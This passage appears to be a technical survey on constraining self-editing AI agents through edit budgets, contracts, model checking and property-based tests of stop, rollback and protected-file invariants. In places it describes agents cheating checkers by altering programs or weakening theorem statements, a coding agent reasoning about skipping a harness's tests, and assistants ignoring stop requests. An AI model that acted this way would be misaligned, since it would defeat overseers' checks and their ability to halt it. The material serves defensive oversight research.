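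The rule also limits the number of edits. If the true error starts at 30% and the best classifier in the family has an error of 10%, at most $(0.30 - 0.10)/0.01 = 20$ edits can each lower the error by a full percentage point. If the gate reuses the same validation data, it can accept at most three edits, because the measured error starts no higher than about 33.6%, cannot fall below about 6.4%, and has to drop by 8.2 points each time.

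Nobody knows how to usefully calculate the VC dimension of a language model with editable files. We can bound it crudely if the model is fixed, its answers are deterministic and we look only at whether it says yes or no. With $b$ bits of editable text there are at most $2^b$ versions, so the VC dimension is at most $b$. Twelve files of 10,000 bytes each contain 960,000 bits, and the operator would need tens of millions of validation tasks to measure every version's error to within 0.1. If the assistant could adjust only three settings with ten values each, there would be 1,000 versions and a VC dimension of at most 9. This bound can therefore give a meaningful guarantee when the editable part is very small, but not when it consists of ordinary prompts and code.

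Wang and colleagues accept that modern neural networks often learn well despite a capacity far beyond what such bounds allow. They claim only that without a cap on capacity, no guarantee holds for every possible distribution of data. Their guarantees also assume that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which is doubtful for an assistant whose own work changes the code it will see next.

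### Small edits

Allowing only small edits does not avoid these difficulties by itself, because small losses add up. Wei and colleagues show that if each edit may raise the error on an old set of tasks by a certain amount, the total increase is guaranteed only to stay within the sum of those amounts. With an allowance of one percentage point per edit, the coding assistant could lose 20 points in 20 edits without failing a check. If the gate compared every candidate with version 0 instead of its predecessor, the total loss would stay within one point, apart from measurement error.

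A limit on the distance from version 0 can also make the reachable set small enough to search. In the example with 40 settings, about 760,000 versions differ from the original in at most five settings. At one second per version, the checker could test them all in nine days.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to learning rules. For one common type of training, they bound the expected gap between performance on the training data and on new data by capping the sum of the step sizes, not the size of each step. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* tests this on a small artificial classification task. One learner stopped when its steps added up to 2.40, while the other continued to 5.76. Their accuracy was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%), but the gap between training and test loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. This is weak evidence, since the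 spread around each figure was larger than the difference between them.

The length of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. If the assistant's prompt contains the sentence "Do not email customers without approval", deleting the word "not" reverses it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a less obvious example, in which an agent has a note from one task to retry with a shorter plan. After some failures, it rewrites the note as a requirement to ask for confirmation whenever a task involves external accounts. This change is an improvement, but rewriting one sentence has turned advice about a single episode into a rule for a whole class of tasks. A mistaken note could come to affect more tasks in the same way.

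Finally, limiting each version of a program does not necessarily limit the whole family of rules it can reach through edits. Suppose each version contains a single fixed rule for classifying points. Each version then has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible. But if an edit can replace the rule with any other, the reachable family contains every rule, and the program can fit any data. The capacity gate therefore needs a single family fixed in advance. The cap on the polynomials' degree works because the polynomials of degree at most 9 include all those of lower degree.

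### What the limits cost

Each limit excludes some improvements. Wei and colleagues compared a method that could revise an agent's runtime code and written skills with one that could revise only the skills. On SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, the first method scored between 5.7 and 11.4 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Hyperagents also improved partly by changing the procedure that writes its modifications, which a cautious operator might well have closed to editing.

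Trying fewer candidates makes it less likely that any of them is good. If each candidate has a probability $P$ of being good, the chance of at least one among $N$ independent candidates is $1-(1-P)^N$. For $P = 0.05$, this is 23% with five candidates and 92% with fifty. More candidates also give chance more opportunities to make a bad one look good, so the gate has to demand a larger measured gain. For at most $N$ candidates in each of $r$ rounds and $m$ fresh validation tasks per round, Wei and colleagues derive the margin

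$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(Nr/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With 20 rounds, 1,000 tasks per round and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 12.3 percentage points for five candidates per round and 14.1 for fifty, so a wider search increases it only slightly. The need for 20,000 fresh tasks is the greater burden. They must be fresh because the formula does not hold if the gate reuses tasks whose results influenced later candidates.

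A strict gate may also reject good candidates because it has too little evidence. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, tested this on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems. They used three methods to generate 288 modifications and set a target for gains on failed tasks and for changes on solved ones. In extra tests, between 26% and 39% of the modifications met the target, depending on the method, but the gate, which used 48 validation tasks for each group, accepted only two modifications.

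Some of those rejections were probably right, because a modification could meet the lenient target and still be worse overall. But further runs of one rejected modification showed a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on the extra tasks. The gate had estimated the modification's gain on failed tasks at well above the 5-point target, but rejected it because the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.8 points.

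Cai and colleagues also show that protecting old abilities can limit how far an agent improves. Their basic rule allows a certain average change on tasks the agent could already do, and assumes that the full allowed change could be a loss. Suppose the score is the share of tasks solved, the allowed change is 0.1 and the evaluation errors add up to 0.05. Once the agent solves about 86% of its tasks, the rule can no longer confirm any improvement, even one that preserves every old ability.

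A second rule measures each candidate's actual losses and can accept improvements beyond that ceiling. But the remaining gains shrink as the agent gets better, and smaller gains take more evidence to confirm. In the worst case, the number of evaluation runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the room left for improvement. With a fixed evaluation budget, the agent may therefore eventually find better versions of itself that the gate can't accept because the budget is too small to confirm they are better.

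## Pre- and postconditions, and proofs that they hold

The coding assistant can change itself only through *apply edit*. If that operation preserves the operator's three invariants every time it runs, those invariants hold in every version the assistant can reach. To prove that the operation preserves them, the operator first has to write its contract, meaning the preconditions it needs and the postconditions it guarantees.

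### The contract of *apply edit*

Suppose the assistant is running version $v$ with $b$ edits left, and the gate has accepted an edit that would produce version $v'$. As a Hoare triple, the contract for installing the edit is

$$\left\{\begin{array}{l} \text{halted} = \text{false} \\ \text{budget} = b > 0 \\ \text{changed files} \subseteq \text{open files} \\ s_v \in \text{archive} \end{array}\right\}\ \textit{install } v'\ \left\{\begin{array}{l} \text{the stop listener works} \\ \text{restoring } s_v \text{ gives back } v \\ \text{budget} = b - 1 \\ \text{the checker is unchanged} \end{array}\right\}$$

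Each precondition prevents a particular failure. A halted assistant that could still install edits might install one that restarts it. If no edits were left, installing another would lower the budget to −1. An edit to a closed file could alter the stop listener or the checker. Without the snapshot $s_v$, there would be nothing to restore.

The operator also has to specify that the operation leaves the older snapshots and the `halted` flag unchanged. Otherwise, an operation that deleted the snapshot of version 3 while installing version 13 would satisfy every clause.

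The preconditions must be true at the moment of installation, not just when the checker reads them. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One wants to spend 45,000 and the other 60,000, so each sees enough money for its own purchase, but together they overspend. Similarly, two copies of the assistant that share one remaining edit could both see that it is available and both install something. Sterling proposes sending every proposed change to a single program that sees the whole state and checks the invariants before each change. The fixed checker can do this by handling one edit at a time.

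The contract also assumes that the gate has accepted the edit, which is a fact about the past. *Soteria* (2026) handles such facts by supplementing the contracts of individual tools with rules about the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls. One rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that same reservation. For the assistant, the rule would be that it may make an edit only if the gate has already accepted that same edit.

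An edit must be byte-for-byte the same as the version that was approved, or the assistant could change it after approval. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the build scripts in a runtime whose agents can write their own tools. A person approves a script by storing a digital fingerprint of its contents, so any later change to the script cancels the approval.

### Which clauses the checker can decide

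The checker can decide some of these clauses by reading files and numbers. Others concern what a version will do when it runs.

| Clause | What the checker compares | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Not halted | the flag | whether someone sets it a moment later |
| Budget left, then reduced by one | one number | nothing |
| Only open files changed | the list of changed files | whether closed code depends on an open file |
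| Snapshot stored | the fingerprint of the copy | nothing |
| Stop listener works | the bytes of its file | whether a request still reaches it and stops everything |
| Old version restorable | the files after a trial restore | whether they behave as before |
| Checker unchanged | the fingerprints of its files | whether it was correct to begin with |

The clauses about the listener and the old version are difficult to check because no program can decide questions about behaviour for every possible version. The operator can replace them with stricter clauses about files. For example, if a supervisor outside the editable code is responsible for stopping the system, engineers can establish once that it stops any version. From then on, the checker only has to confirm that the supervisor's files and permissions have not changed.

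A test that the listener and the checker are "unchanged" should cover everything they depend on. The listener's file may be identical to the original and still call a function in a file that the assistant has edited. *FormaTheoria* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean and must not alter the statements they are proving. Lean lets code generate other code, so checking the source text can miss a change. The system instead fingerprints each statement as Lean's core represents it, and rejects the agent's work if any fingerprint differs.

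An unchanged checker may also be wrong, like the exploitable scoring programs that Ganesan describes in the Infinity Machine.

### Asking, checking and removing the ability

How firmly a clause holds depends on how the operator enforces it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of enforcement. A *prompt-only* constraint is an instruction to the model, such as "do not edit the stop listener". A *code-checked* constraint is one that a program tests, for instance by comparing file names. A *capability-bound* constraint is one that the system has no means to break, for instance because it lacks permission to write to the file. *PACE*, a self-editing agent from 2026, has a code-checked rule against editing the functions that call its model. Any attempt to do so raises an error, and the system discards the edit.

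Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the code calls a language model and acts on the reply. One AI agent read a description of each call's job, without seeing the code, and listed the constraints the call needed. Another listed the constraints that the code enforced, and a third compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the results. Although 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% enforced every constraint they needed.

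STORM, a research assistant program, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to reply with exactly "Yes." or "No." STORM rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" counts as approval. If the coding assistant's gate consults a model, the gate should treat any reply other than an explicit acceptance as a rejection.

The researchers identified 60 ways in which these gaps could let a bad reply cause harm, and got a real model to trigger 38 of them. Small code changes that enforced the missing constraints stopped all 38.

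Removing an ability gives the strongest protection, but it can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Eisenach and colleagues tested agents on 37 command-line tasks. With a general-purpose shell and no review of its commands, their system solved 41.7% within three attempts. When they allowed only tools whose effects the system could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%.

### Proving a contract for a program that calls a model

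*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surrounds every language model call with code that guarantees an acceptable result. A proof about the program therefore doesn't require knowing what the model will answer, even when the program's next step depends on that answer.

In their system, a language model called the planner writes an agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a precondition $\Phi$ and a postcondition $\Psi$ for the whole agent. The method has four stages:

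1. **Ideation.** The planner gives each model call its own contract and writes a *fallback*, which is ordinary code that satisfies this contract without using a model. Dafny verifies the fallback.
2. **Search.** The planner writes a complete program that uses these guarded calls.
3. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove that the program satisfies the user's contract, relying only on what each guarded call guarantees. If the proof fails, the planner sees where and tries again.
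4. **Learning.** Once the proof succeeds, training adjusts the weights of the models inside the program.

When the program runs, a guarded call takes an answer from the model and checks it against the contract. If the answer fails, the call adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, which is a form of *rejection sampling*. After five failures, the call returns the fallback's result.

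So the returned answer has either passed the check or come from the fallback. In both cases it satisfies the call's contract. This argument makes no assumption about the model's weights $\theta$, so the proof covers all of them:

$$\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } x:\quad \Phi(x) \rightarrow \Psi\big(x, f_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the agent's output on input $x$. Training changes only $\theta$, so it cannot invalidate the proof. A badly trained model makes the agent fall back more often, and the result may be useless, but it still satisfies the contract.

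Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to recover a formula from noisy measurements. The user knows that the result must be at least $x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ for larger $x$. One candidate program computes $ax + b$, where small neural networks choose $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. The verifier rejects this program because both networks could return 0, for instance, which would make the result 0 for every $x$.

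Another candidate computes $a x^d$, with $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. Any values in those ranges satisfy both bounds, so the verifier accepts the candidate. If a network outputs a value outside its range, the fallback changes it to the nearest limit. Training then produced $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, very close to the true formula, $\sqrt{1.23x}$.

The coding assistant could use the same construction to propose edits. The contract would require an edit to change only open files and leave code that parses. The fallback would be an empty edit.

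### Results and assumptions

Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the best existing method on each task. In HumanEvalDafny, the agent must add annotations to a program so that Dafny can verify it, and the contract forbids any other change. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent must write an expression with valid syntax for each school mathematics problem. In the airline part of τ²-bench, the agent serves customers, and every tool call must comply with the company's policy.

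| Task | Best baseline: success | Best baseline: violations | SEVerA: success | SEVerA: violations | SEVerA: fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 4.0% | 97.0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | 2.1% | 66.0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% | 21.6% |

The theorem predicts the absence of violations. The higher success rates are more surprising, since constraints could have made the tasks harder to solve. Without constraints, the same search method solved 84.8% of HumanEvalDafny and violated the contract in 5.1% of cases. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that ruling out shortcuts, such as altering the program to be verified, steers the planner towards better agents. The fallback contributed little, since on its own it solved at most 5.4% of any of the three tasks.

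Of the three tasks in the table, only GSM-Symbolic tests whether a model can improve by training under the proof. The researchers could not access the weights of the model they used for HumanEvalDafny, and the airline conversations were so long that training on them would have taken too much compute. On GSM-Symbolic, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% without any violation. However, the test set had only 47 problems after the researchers set aside 50 for training and three as examples, so the gain was from 25 correct answers to 31. The baseline's violation rate of 2.1% is one problem.

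The proof depends on checkers that the user supplies and SEVerA does not verify. Earlier agents had altered the initial values of variables, and checkers that compared text did not detect this. Banerjee and colleagues use a checker that compares the structure of the two programs, but if it had a similar gap, the proof would still succeed and agents could still cheat. The method also assumes that the other library functions satisfy their contracts, always finish and have no side effects, and that Dafny translates the verified program into Python correctly.

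A contract also needs a fallback. Returning the program unchanged is an easy one to write, but a contract that requires a patch that fixes the bug has no such fallback, because ordinary code that could always produce the patch would make the model unnecessary. The contracts in these experiments therefore mostly concern the form of an answer or whether a step is permitted. On GSM-Symbolic, a third of the answers were wrong but still satisfied the contract, which required only a well-formed expression.

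The contract for the assistant's edits has the same weakness. An edit can meet it by changing only open files and parsing correctly, and still prevent the assistant from finishing a job or leave a background process running after a stop request. SEVerA's contracts also set no limits on model calls or computing time, so the checker would still have to enforce the budget.

### Checking every state of a small model

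*Model checking* is another kind of proof, concerned with the order of events. An engineer describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps, and a program lists every state those steps can reach and checks that the invariant holds in each. If a state violates the invariant, the program returns the steps leading there as a *counterexample*.

For example, we can model *apply edit* with the budget, the `halted` flag and one of three stages: ready, checked and saved. The steps are:

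- **Check:** if the assistant is not halted and has edits left, move from ready to checked.
- **Save:** store the snapshot and move from checked to saved.
- **Install:** install the edit, lower the budget by one and return to ready.
- **Stop:** set `halted` to true, at any stage.

With a budget of 20, this model has 122 reachable states. A search that starts with the shortest sequences soon finds a faulty one: check, save, stop, install. The checker reads the flag before the operator sets it, so the edit is installed in a halted assistant. The repair is to read the flag again and install the edit in one uninterruptible step.

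A test would find this fault only if it sent the stop request at the right moment, whereas a model checker tries every order. *TraceFix* (2026) checks how several agents coordinate by using the model checker TLC to explore every possible order of their steps within set limits, such as a cap on the number of waiting messages. If a run would exceed those limits, the system reports a violation instead of silently cutting the run short.

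The number of states grows quickly as a model becomes more detailed, just as the reachable set did with 40 on/off settings. The assistant's prompt and model weights have far too many possible values to check exhaustively, so engineers usually model only the code that decides which actions are allowed.

### The 291 states of Antahkarana

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, by Soni, applies this method to Antahkarana, a runtime for agents that can revise their own policy. A component called the control ring checks every proposed action. For each action it allows, it issues a *token*, which permits that action alone. The part that carries out actions runs only those with a valid token. A supervisor can also pause or kill the agent.

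The model of this machinery has 291 reachable states, and a program checks three properties in all of them:

- **Authorised action:** no action happens without a matching, unexpired token that the ring issued in the same time step.
- **Stopping:** after the supervisor pauses or kills an agent, that agent does nothing in any later time step.
- **Single-use permission:** an agent cannot use a token twice.

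A checker with a bug could report success every time. Soni therefore builds a deliberately broken version of the model for each property and requires the checker to find the fault. The shortest possible counterexamples, which the checker found, took 4 steps for an action that bypassed the ring, 8 for an agent that escaped the supervisor, and 5 for a reused token. If a later change to the checker made it miss one of these faults, the release would fail its tests.

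Running the checker on deliberately broken models shows that it can detect the faults somebody thought to insert. For the coding assistant, the operator could insert one fault per clause of the contract, such as an installation that skips the snapshot or leaves the budget unchanged.

A correct model is of little use if the running code doesn't follow it, so Soni's tests replay records of the system's execution, called *traces*, against the model. The release fails if the model doesn't permit every recorded step. One million traces passed, and the tests rejected a handmade trace in which an action bypassed the ring.

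The two checks catch opposite errors. A model that permitted everything would accept every trace but violate the three properties, while one that permitted too little would satisfy the properties but reject traces of normal operation.

The million traces were synthetic, however, so they are weaker evidence about the running code than recordings of real use would be. Replay also covers only events that the software records. If an edit let the assistant send emails directly, without going through the ring, and this new route wrote nothing to the log, replay would not detect it. The model has no such step either, so the proof depends on closing every other route to an action, for example by withholding the email password from the assistant.

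*AgentRFC* (2026) tests the match between model and code in the opposite direction, by trying counterexamples from a model on running software to see whether a fault in the model is also a fault in the code. When a trace and a model diverge, the cause may be hard to find because the replay may stop many steps later, as *Specula* (2026) notes. *Specula* provides a debugger for tracing back to where the divergence began.

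Antahkarana also has a separate model, with 72 possible inputs, of the gate that accepts self-improvements. The gate must accept only a strict, verified gain, the system must not be able to edit the gate, and the operator must be able to reverse every accepted change in one step. In a run with a real model, accuracy on new questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

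Soni points out that all these results are exhaustive only for small models. They do not cover the learned component that scores an action's risk. If that component gives a dangerous action a low score, the ring may issue a valid token for it, and the action then satisfies all three properties.

### From a bounded check to a proof for any size

Listing the states with a budget of 20 does not prove that a property holds with a budget of 1,000. An inductive proof can cover every budget, but it often has to prove a stronger property than the one the operator cares about.

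Let $e$ be the number of edits so far, and suppose the operator wants to prove that $e \le 20$. A state with $e = 20$ and a budget of 5 satisfies this inequality, but one more edit gives $e = 21$. Although the assistant can never reach this state, the inequality alone does not exclude it, so the inductive step fails. The operator can fix this by proving the stronger statement from the bounded-search invariant, that $e + \text{budget} = 20$ and $\text{budget} \ge 0$.

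An edit raises $e$ by one and lowers the budget by one, so their sum stays the same. The precondition requires at least one edit to be left, so the budget cannot become negative. Together, the two parts imply $e \le 20$, and the same argument works for any starting budget.

Finding the stronger statement is usually the hard part. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents find such statements for descriptions of real systems. An agent proposes a statement and uses a model checker to look for a state where the statement is true but becomes false after one step. It then refines the statement to exclude that state. The model checker only helps with the search, and a separate proof checker has to accept the final proof.

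### Is it always safe to tighten a policy?

Antahkarana may make its own policy stricter without approval, but a person must approve any change that makes it looser. A program classifies each change by comparing the current and proposed policies, so the system cannot get a looser rule through by describing it as stricter. The proposed change must also pass tests on recorded attacks and past cases, and the system must correctly predict the change's effect.

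In Soni's demonstration, the system automatically lowered its threshold for notifying a person from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 after it received evidence of near misses.

Tightening is safe for a property such as "no unauthorised action happens" because, like adding a rule to a fixed checker, it permits nothing new. But tightening can also block actions that prevent harm. If the assistant has published a password by mistake, somebody has to change it quickly, and a rule that blocks all password changes would prolong the leak.

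More notifications can also make each one less useful. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions above it from 20% to 41%. An operator who gets twice as many alerts may start approving alerts without reading them. An attacker could stage near misses to make the system block more and more legitimate work. The tests on past cases offer some protection, but only if those cases include the work that the new rule would block.

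A more serious problem is that people's actions pass through the same control ring in Antahkarana. The supervisor's stop command appears to be separate, but if restoring a version or approving a looser rule has to go through the ring, the system could tighten its policy enough to block the action needed to correct it, which would break the undoing invariant.

Restoring an old version can also conflict with the tightening rule, because a snapshot that contains the policy may bring back looser rules. The operator should store the policy outside the snapshot, like the budget and the `halted` flag, and treat any return to an older policy as a loosening that needs approval.

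The operator can check for these problems in a model by adding the property that an authorised person can always stop the system, restore it or loosen its policy. The operator only needs to check the strictest policy the system could adopt, because every looser policy permits any action that this one permits. If the property holds under that policy, tightening will not block these three actions, though it may still block useful work.

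### What a proof establishes

A proof shows that the model or code it describes has the property as written, provided that the parts the proof relies on work. Eisenach and colleagues, for example, list what each of L3M's theorems depends on.

One theorem is that an agent's file tools cannot use a file name that specifies a location outside the agent's own folders. It covers only the text of the name. A link inside a permitted folder can still point elsewhere, so the system also has to check links when it opens a file. Another theorem is that the system can restore a file to the exact bytes it had before an edit, assuming Git's storage returns what it saved. This would prove most of the second postcondition of *apply edit*, but not that the restored version behaves as before.

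Writing the property correctly can be difficult. Eisenach and colleagues wanted to show that no agent in a tree of agents has more authority than the permissions stored for the agent at the top. This was false even for the top agent's direct children, which also get access to their parent's own work, so the researchers proved a weaker bound that allows for this access. If nobody notices such a mistake, the system may enforce the wrong rule. Sterling therefore excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantees of the single-program design.

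The theorems about L3M also concern individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that these checks work together as intended, but have not proved it for the whole runtime. They also assume that the Lean compiler, the operating system and several other programs work correctly. An agent can still cause harm within its permissions, for instance by copying a secret key into a file it is allowed to publish.

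A self-modifying system could also get around a proof by weakening the theorem. L3M is written in Lean, so an edit that makes one of its theorems false will not build. But if the coding assistant could rewrite "the budget is never negative" as "the budget is a number", it could remove the limit and still present a valid proof. The operator therefore has to prevent the assistant from editing the theorem statements, their assumptions and the program that checks the proofs.

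*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that work under such a restriction. They can rewrite their own tools and methods for finding proofs, but a fixed program rechecks every proof with a trusted copy of Lean. *ProofPatch* (2026) also tells the model which statements are locked. If the model changes one, the gate rejects its work and reports what was wrong.

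## Property-based tests of the change operation

A proof about *apply edit* covers every possible run, but only of the model or code it describes. A property-based test runs the assistant's real code on many generated inputs and checks that a general statement holds for each one. It covers far fewer cases than a proof, but it can expose faults in code that nobody has modelled.

### Properties, generators and oracles

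*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced this method with a tool of about 300 lines for testing Haskell programs. In an ordinary test, the programmer picks an input and works out the correct output in advance. With QuickCheck, the programmer writes a *property* that should be true for every input, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original list", and the tool checks it on 100 random lists.

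Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form. If $\text{pre}(x)$ means that $x$ is a valid input for the program $f$, the property is

$$\text{for all } x:\quad \text{pre}(x) \rightarrow P\big(x, f(x)\big).$$

Nobody can try every $x$, so a *generator* produces a sample of inputs, and an *oracle* checks whether each output is acceptable.

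Either the oracle or the generator can be too weak. If the oracle for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order, a program that loses half the list passes. The oracle must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Claessen and Hughes describe a weak generator. To test a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, they generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones. All 100 tests passed, but in one run 43 of them used an empty list, and in another only 19 used a list with more than one element. Long random lists are rarely in order, so the tool had discarded most of them. They fixed this with a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

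### Shrinking

A random input that causes a failure is usually full of irrelevant detail. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows a failing search tree with 31 nodes, only one of which matters. Property-based tools therefore *shrink* a failing input. They try smaller variants, keep the first that still fails, and continue from there until every smaller variant passes. The result may not be the smallest possible failing input, because the tool only tries variants of the one it has.

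In QuickCheck, a separate function proposes the smaller variants. This function doesn't automatically apply the generator's rules, so it may turn a valid tree into an invalid one. Hypothesis, a Python library, instead records the random choices behind an input, simplifies those choices and runs the generator again, so the shrunk input still satisfies the rules. This is convenient, but when Keles and colleagues compared three Haskell libraries, QuickCheck's approach was usually faster and its final results were about as good.

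### Generated sequences of operations

What *apply edit* does depends on everything that happened before, unlike a sorting program, which has no memory. *Stateful* testing therefore generates sequences of operations as input. According to the *Stateful tests* page of the Hypothesis library's manual, the tester defines the operations and their preconditions, and the library chains the operations together at random and checks the invariants after every step. The expected results come from a simple model that runs alongside the real system. The manual's example checks a database on disk against a dictionary in memory.

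In *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane*, Hughes argues for generating such tests because the number of cases grows so quickly. A few tests per feature are manageable, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the number of triples with the cube. Eight operations allow 32,768 different sequences of five.

Stateful tests are especially useful for finding *race conditions*, faults that depend on the timing of two operations. Hughes, in *How I found five lurking race conditions in mnesia with 200 lines*, tested a file-storage program that had been producing unexplained errors every other month at the payments company Klarna. The program had over 6,000 lines and the model fewer than 100. The tests ran several calls in parallel and checked whether the results matched some order of running them one at a time. They exposed five race conditions, and the failing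 test for each shrank to a handful of calls. Developers fixed each one the day after receiving the failing case.

These faults appeared in 0.10% to 0.55% of tests, so a run of 100 tests would catch the rarest about one time in ten.

Some failing sequences remain long even after shrinking. *The sad state of property-based testing libraries* (2024) recounts how a test based on a simple model of LevelDB, a storage program from Google, found a 17-step failure within minutes. Google took weeks to fix it, and within minutes the same test found another failure, this time with 31 steps, which few engineers would think of testing by hand.

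### A test suite for the coding assistant

For the coding assistant, the operations are the things that it, its operator and its environment can do:

```
start:
    agent = version 0 in a fresh sandbox, with a budget of 3 edits
    model = {halted: false, budget: 3, running: v0, saved: {}}

operations:
    check(edit)     the gate examines a generated edit
    save            the checker stores a snapshot
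    activate        the edited version starts running
    work(job)       the agent receives a job
    stop            the operator sends a stop request
    resume          the operator lets the agent run again
    crash           the process dies and restarts
    roll_back(v)    the operator restores a saved version

after every operation:
    update the model
    if model.halted:
        assert the sandbox saw no action after the deadline
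    assert agent.budget == model.budget and agent.budget >= 0
    assert the protected files are unchanged

after roll_back(v), using a running copy of the agent:
    assert its answers to the sample jobs match those of v
```

The model is only a few lines long. A stop request sets `halted`, and only `resume` clears it. Each installed edit lowers the budget by one, and nothing raises it. The sandbox records the assistant's actions, so an edit that switches off the assistant's own log cannot hide a violation.

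The suite splits *apply edit* into `check`, `save` and `activate` so that it can send a stop request or trigger a crash between any two steps. Sending requests at random moments would be much less effective. If the gap between `save` and `activate` lasts 0.2 seconds, a request sent at a random moment in a ten-minute session has a 1 in 3,000 chance of landing in it.

The test's budget also has to be small because Hypothesis runs 50 operations per sequence by default, and each edit takes three. With the real budget of 20, the test could never exceed the limit, since the 21st edit would be complete only after 63 operations. With a budget of three, the fourth edit exceeds the limit after 12 operations.

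The generated edits must include forbidden ones, such as an edit that deletes a snapshot, adds to the budget or writes to a protected file through a link. If every generated edit is harmless, the checks on the budget and the protected files will pass even if the gate doesn't work.

### A lost stop request

Suppose the suite finds a failure in this sequence:

```
work(job 4), check(edit 7), save, activate, work(job 2), crash,
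roll_back(v0), check(edit 3), save, stop, activate, work(job 9)
```

After the last operation, the sandbox records the assistant opening a file, although the operator has stopped it and not resumed it. The library then tries removing operations. The test still fails without the first seven, so the library leaves them out. If it removes `stop`, the test passes because the assistant is allowed to work. The test also passes without the second `activate`, because the assistant stays halted, and without the last `work`, because the assistant has nothing to do.

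Removing `check` or `save` makes the sequence invalid, because `activate` then has nothing to activate. IOHK's *An in-depth look at quickcheck-state-machine* (2019) explains that sequences are hard to generate and shrink because of such dependencies between calls. The preconditions let the library skip invalid sequences.

Finally, the library simplifies the edit and the job:

```
check(empty edit), save, stop, activate, work(job 1)
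```

The failure occurs even with an edit that changes nothing, so the fault must be in *apply edit* itself. The operator reads the code and finds that `save` copies the assistant's entire state, including `halted = false`. `activate` then puts the new version into that copy and writes the copy back, which erases the stop request that arrived in the meantime.

Hughes's slides contain a smaller version of the same mistake. A ticket dispenser reads the last number, adds one and writes the result back. If two customers press the button at the same moment, both can get ticket 1.

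To repair the assistant, the operator stores only the version in the snapshot and makes `activate` check the flag and install the edit in one uninterruptible step. If a stop request and an activation now happen at the same time, the assistant may end up halted in either the old or the new version, but it must not end up running. The model checker could not have found this fault, because the install step in its model never writes to the flag. The five-operation sequence is worth keeping as a permanent test.

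Each shrinking attempt must start in a fresh sandbox. *QuickREST* (2019), which tested web services, notes that every attempt changes the state of a running system, so the shrunk result may not reproduce the error. In its experiments, the order of the calls was right but the parameter values were wrong.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes shrinking unreliable. Suppose the assistant ignores a stop request in one run out of five. If the library removes an irrelevant operation and the assistant happens to obey on the next run, the library keeps that operation in the test case as if it were needed to cause the failure.

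Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* by replacing the language model with a *mock*, which gives prepared replies. They record each step the agent takes and compare it with what should have happened. A mock works well for testing the budget and the protected files, because those limits should hold whatever the model replies. It also works well for testing stopping if a supervisor enforces it, for the same reason. The suite can therefore generate the replies too, including some that try to rewrite the gate or start a background job.

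Mocks also save time. A hundred sequences of 50 operations contain roughly 600 jobs, and a real model would need about ten hours to run them at a minute per job. The operator allows only ten minutes to evaluate each candidate edit. But tests with a mock don't show how the real model responds to a stop request, so the operator still needs the stop tests on recorded work.

Undoing is the hardest of the three invariants to test, because the restored version must behave as the old one did. A test can compare the exact prompts and commands that the two versions produce for the same jobs if it uses a mock model, but with a real model it can only compare how often they succeed. If each version attempts 100 jobs and the old one solves 80%, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, so a smaller loss would probably go unnoticed.

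Both comparisons cover only the sampled jobs. If a snapshot has lost the assistant's note about handling refunds, the restored version will appear correct until a job involves a refund.

The assistant might also behave differently in the sandbox, because three edits, two crashes and a stop request within a minute are unlike ordinary use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records a coding agent reasoning about how a test harness could skip its end-to-end tests under certain conditions. Using jobs from past sessions would make the tests more realistic. Even if the assistant recognises a test, it cannot change how the supervisor and the fixed checker behave.

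### Planted faults

Engineers can check whether a test suite detects faults by planting some in the system and counting how many the suite catches, just as Soni gave a model checker broken models. The suite should fail with the fault in place and pass without it. If it only had to fail, a suite that always failed would be counted as catching every fault.

For the coding assistant, the operator could start with these five:

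| Planted fault | Shortest sequence that exposes it | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Activation writes back an old `halted` flag | check, save, stop, activate, work | stopping |
| A restart clears the `halted` flag | stop, crash, work | stopping |
| The snapshot leaves out the notes | check, save, activate, roll_back | undoing |
| A rollback gives back used edits | check, save, activate, roll_back | limits |
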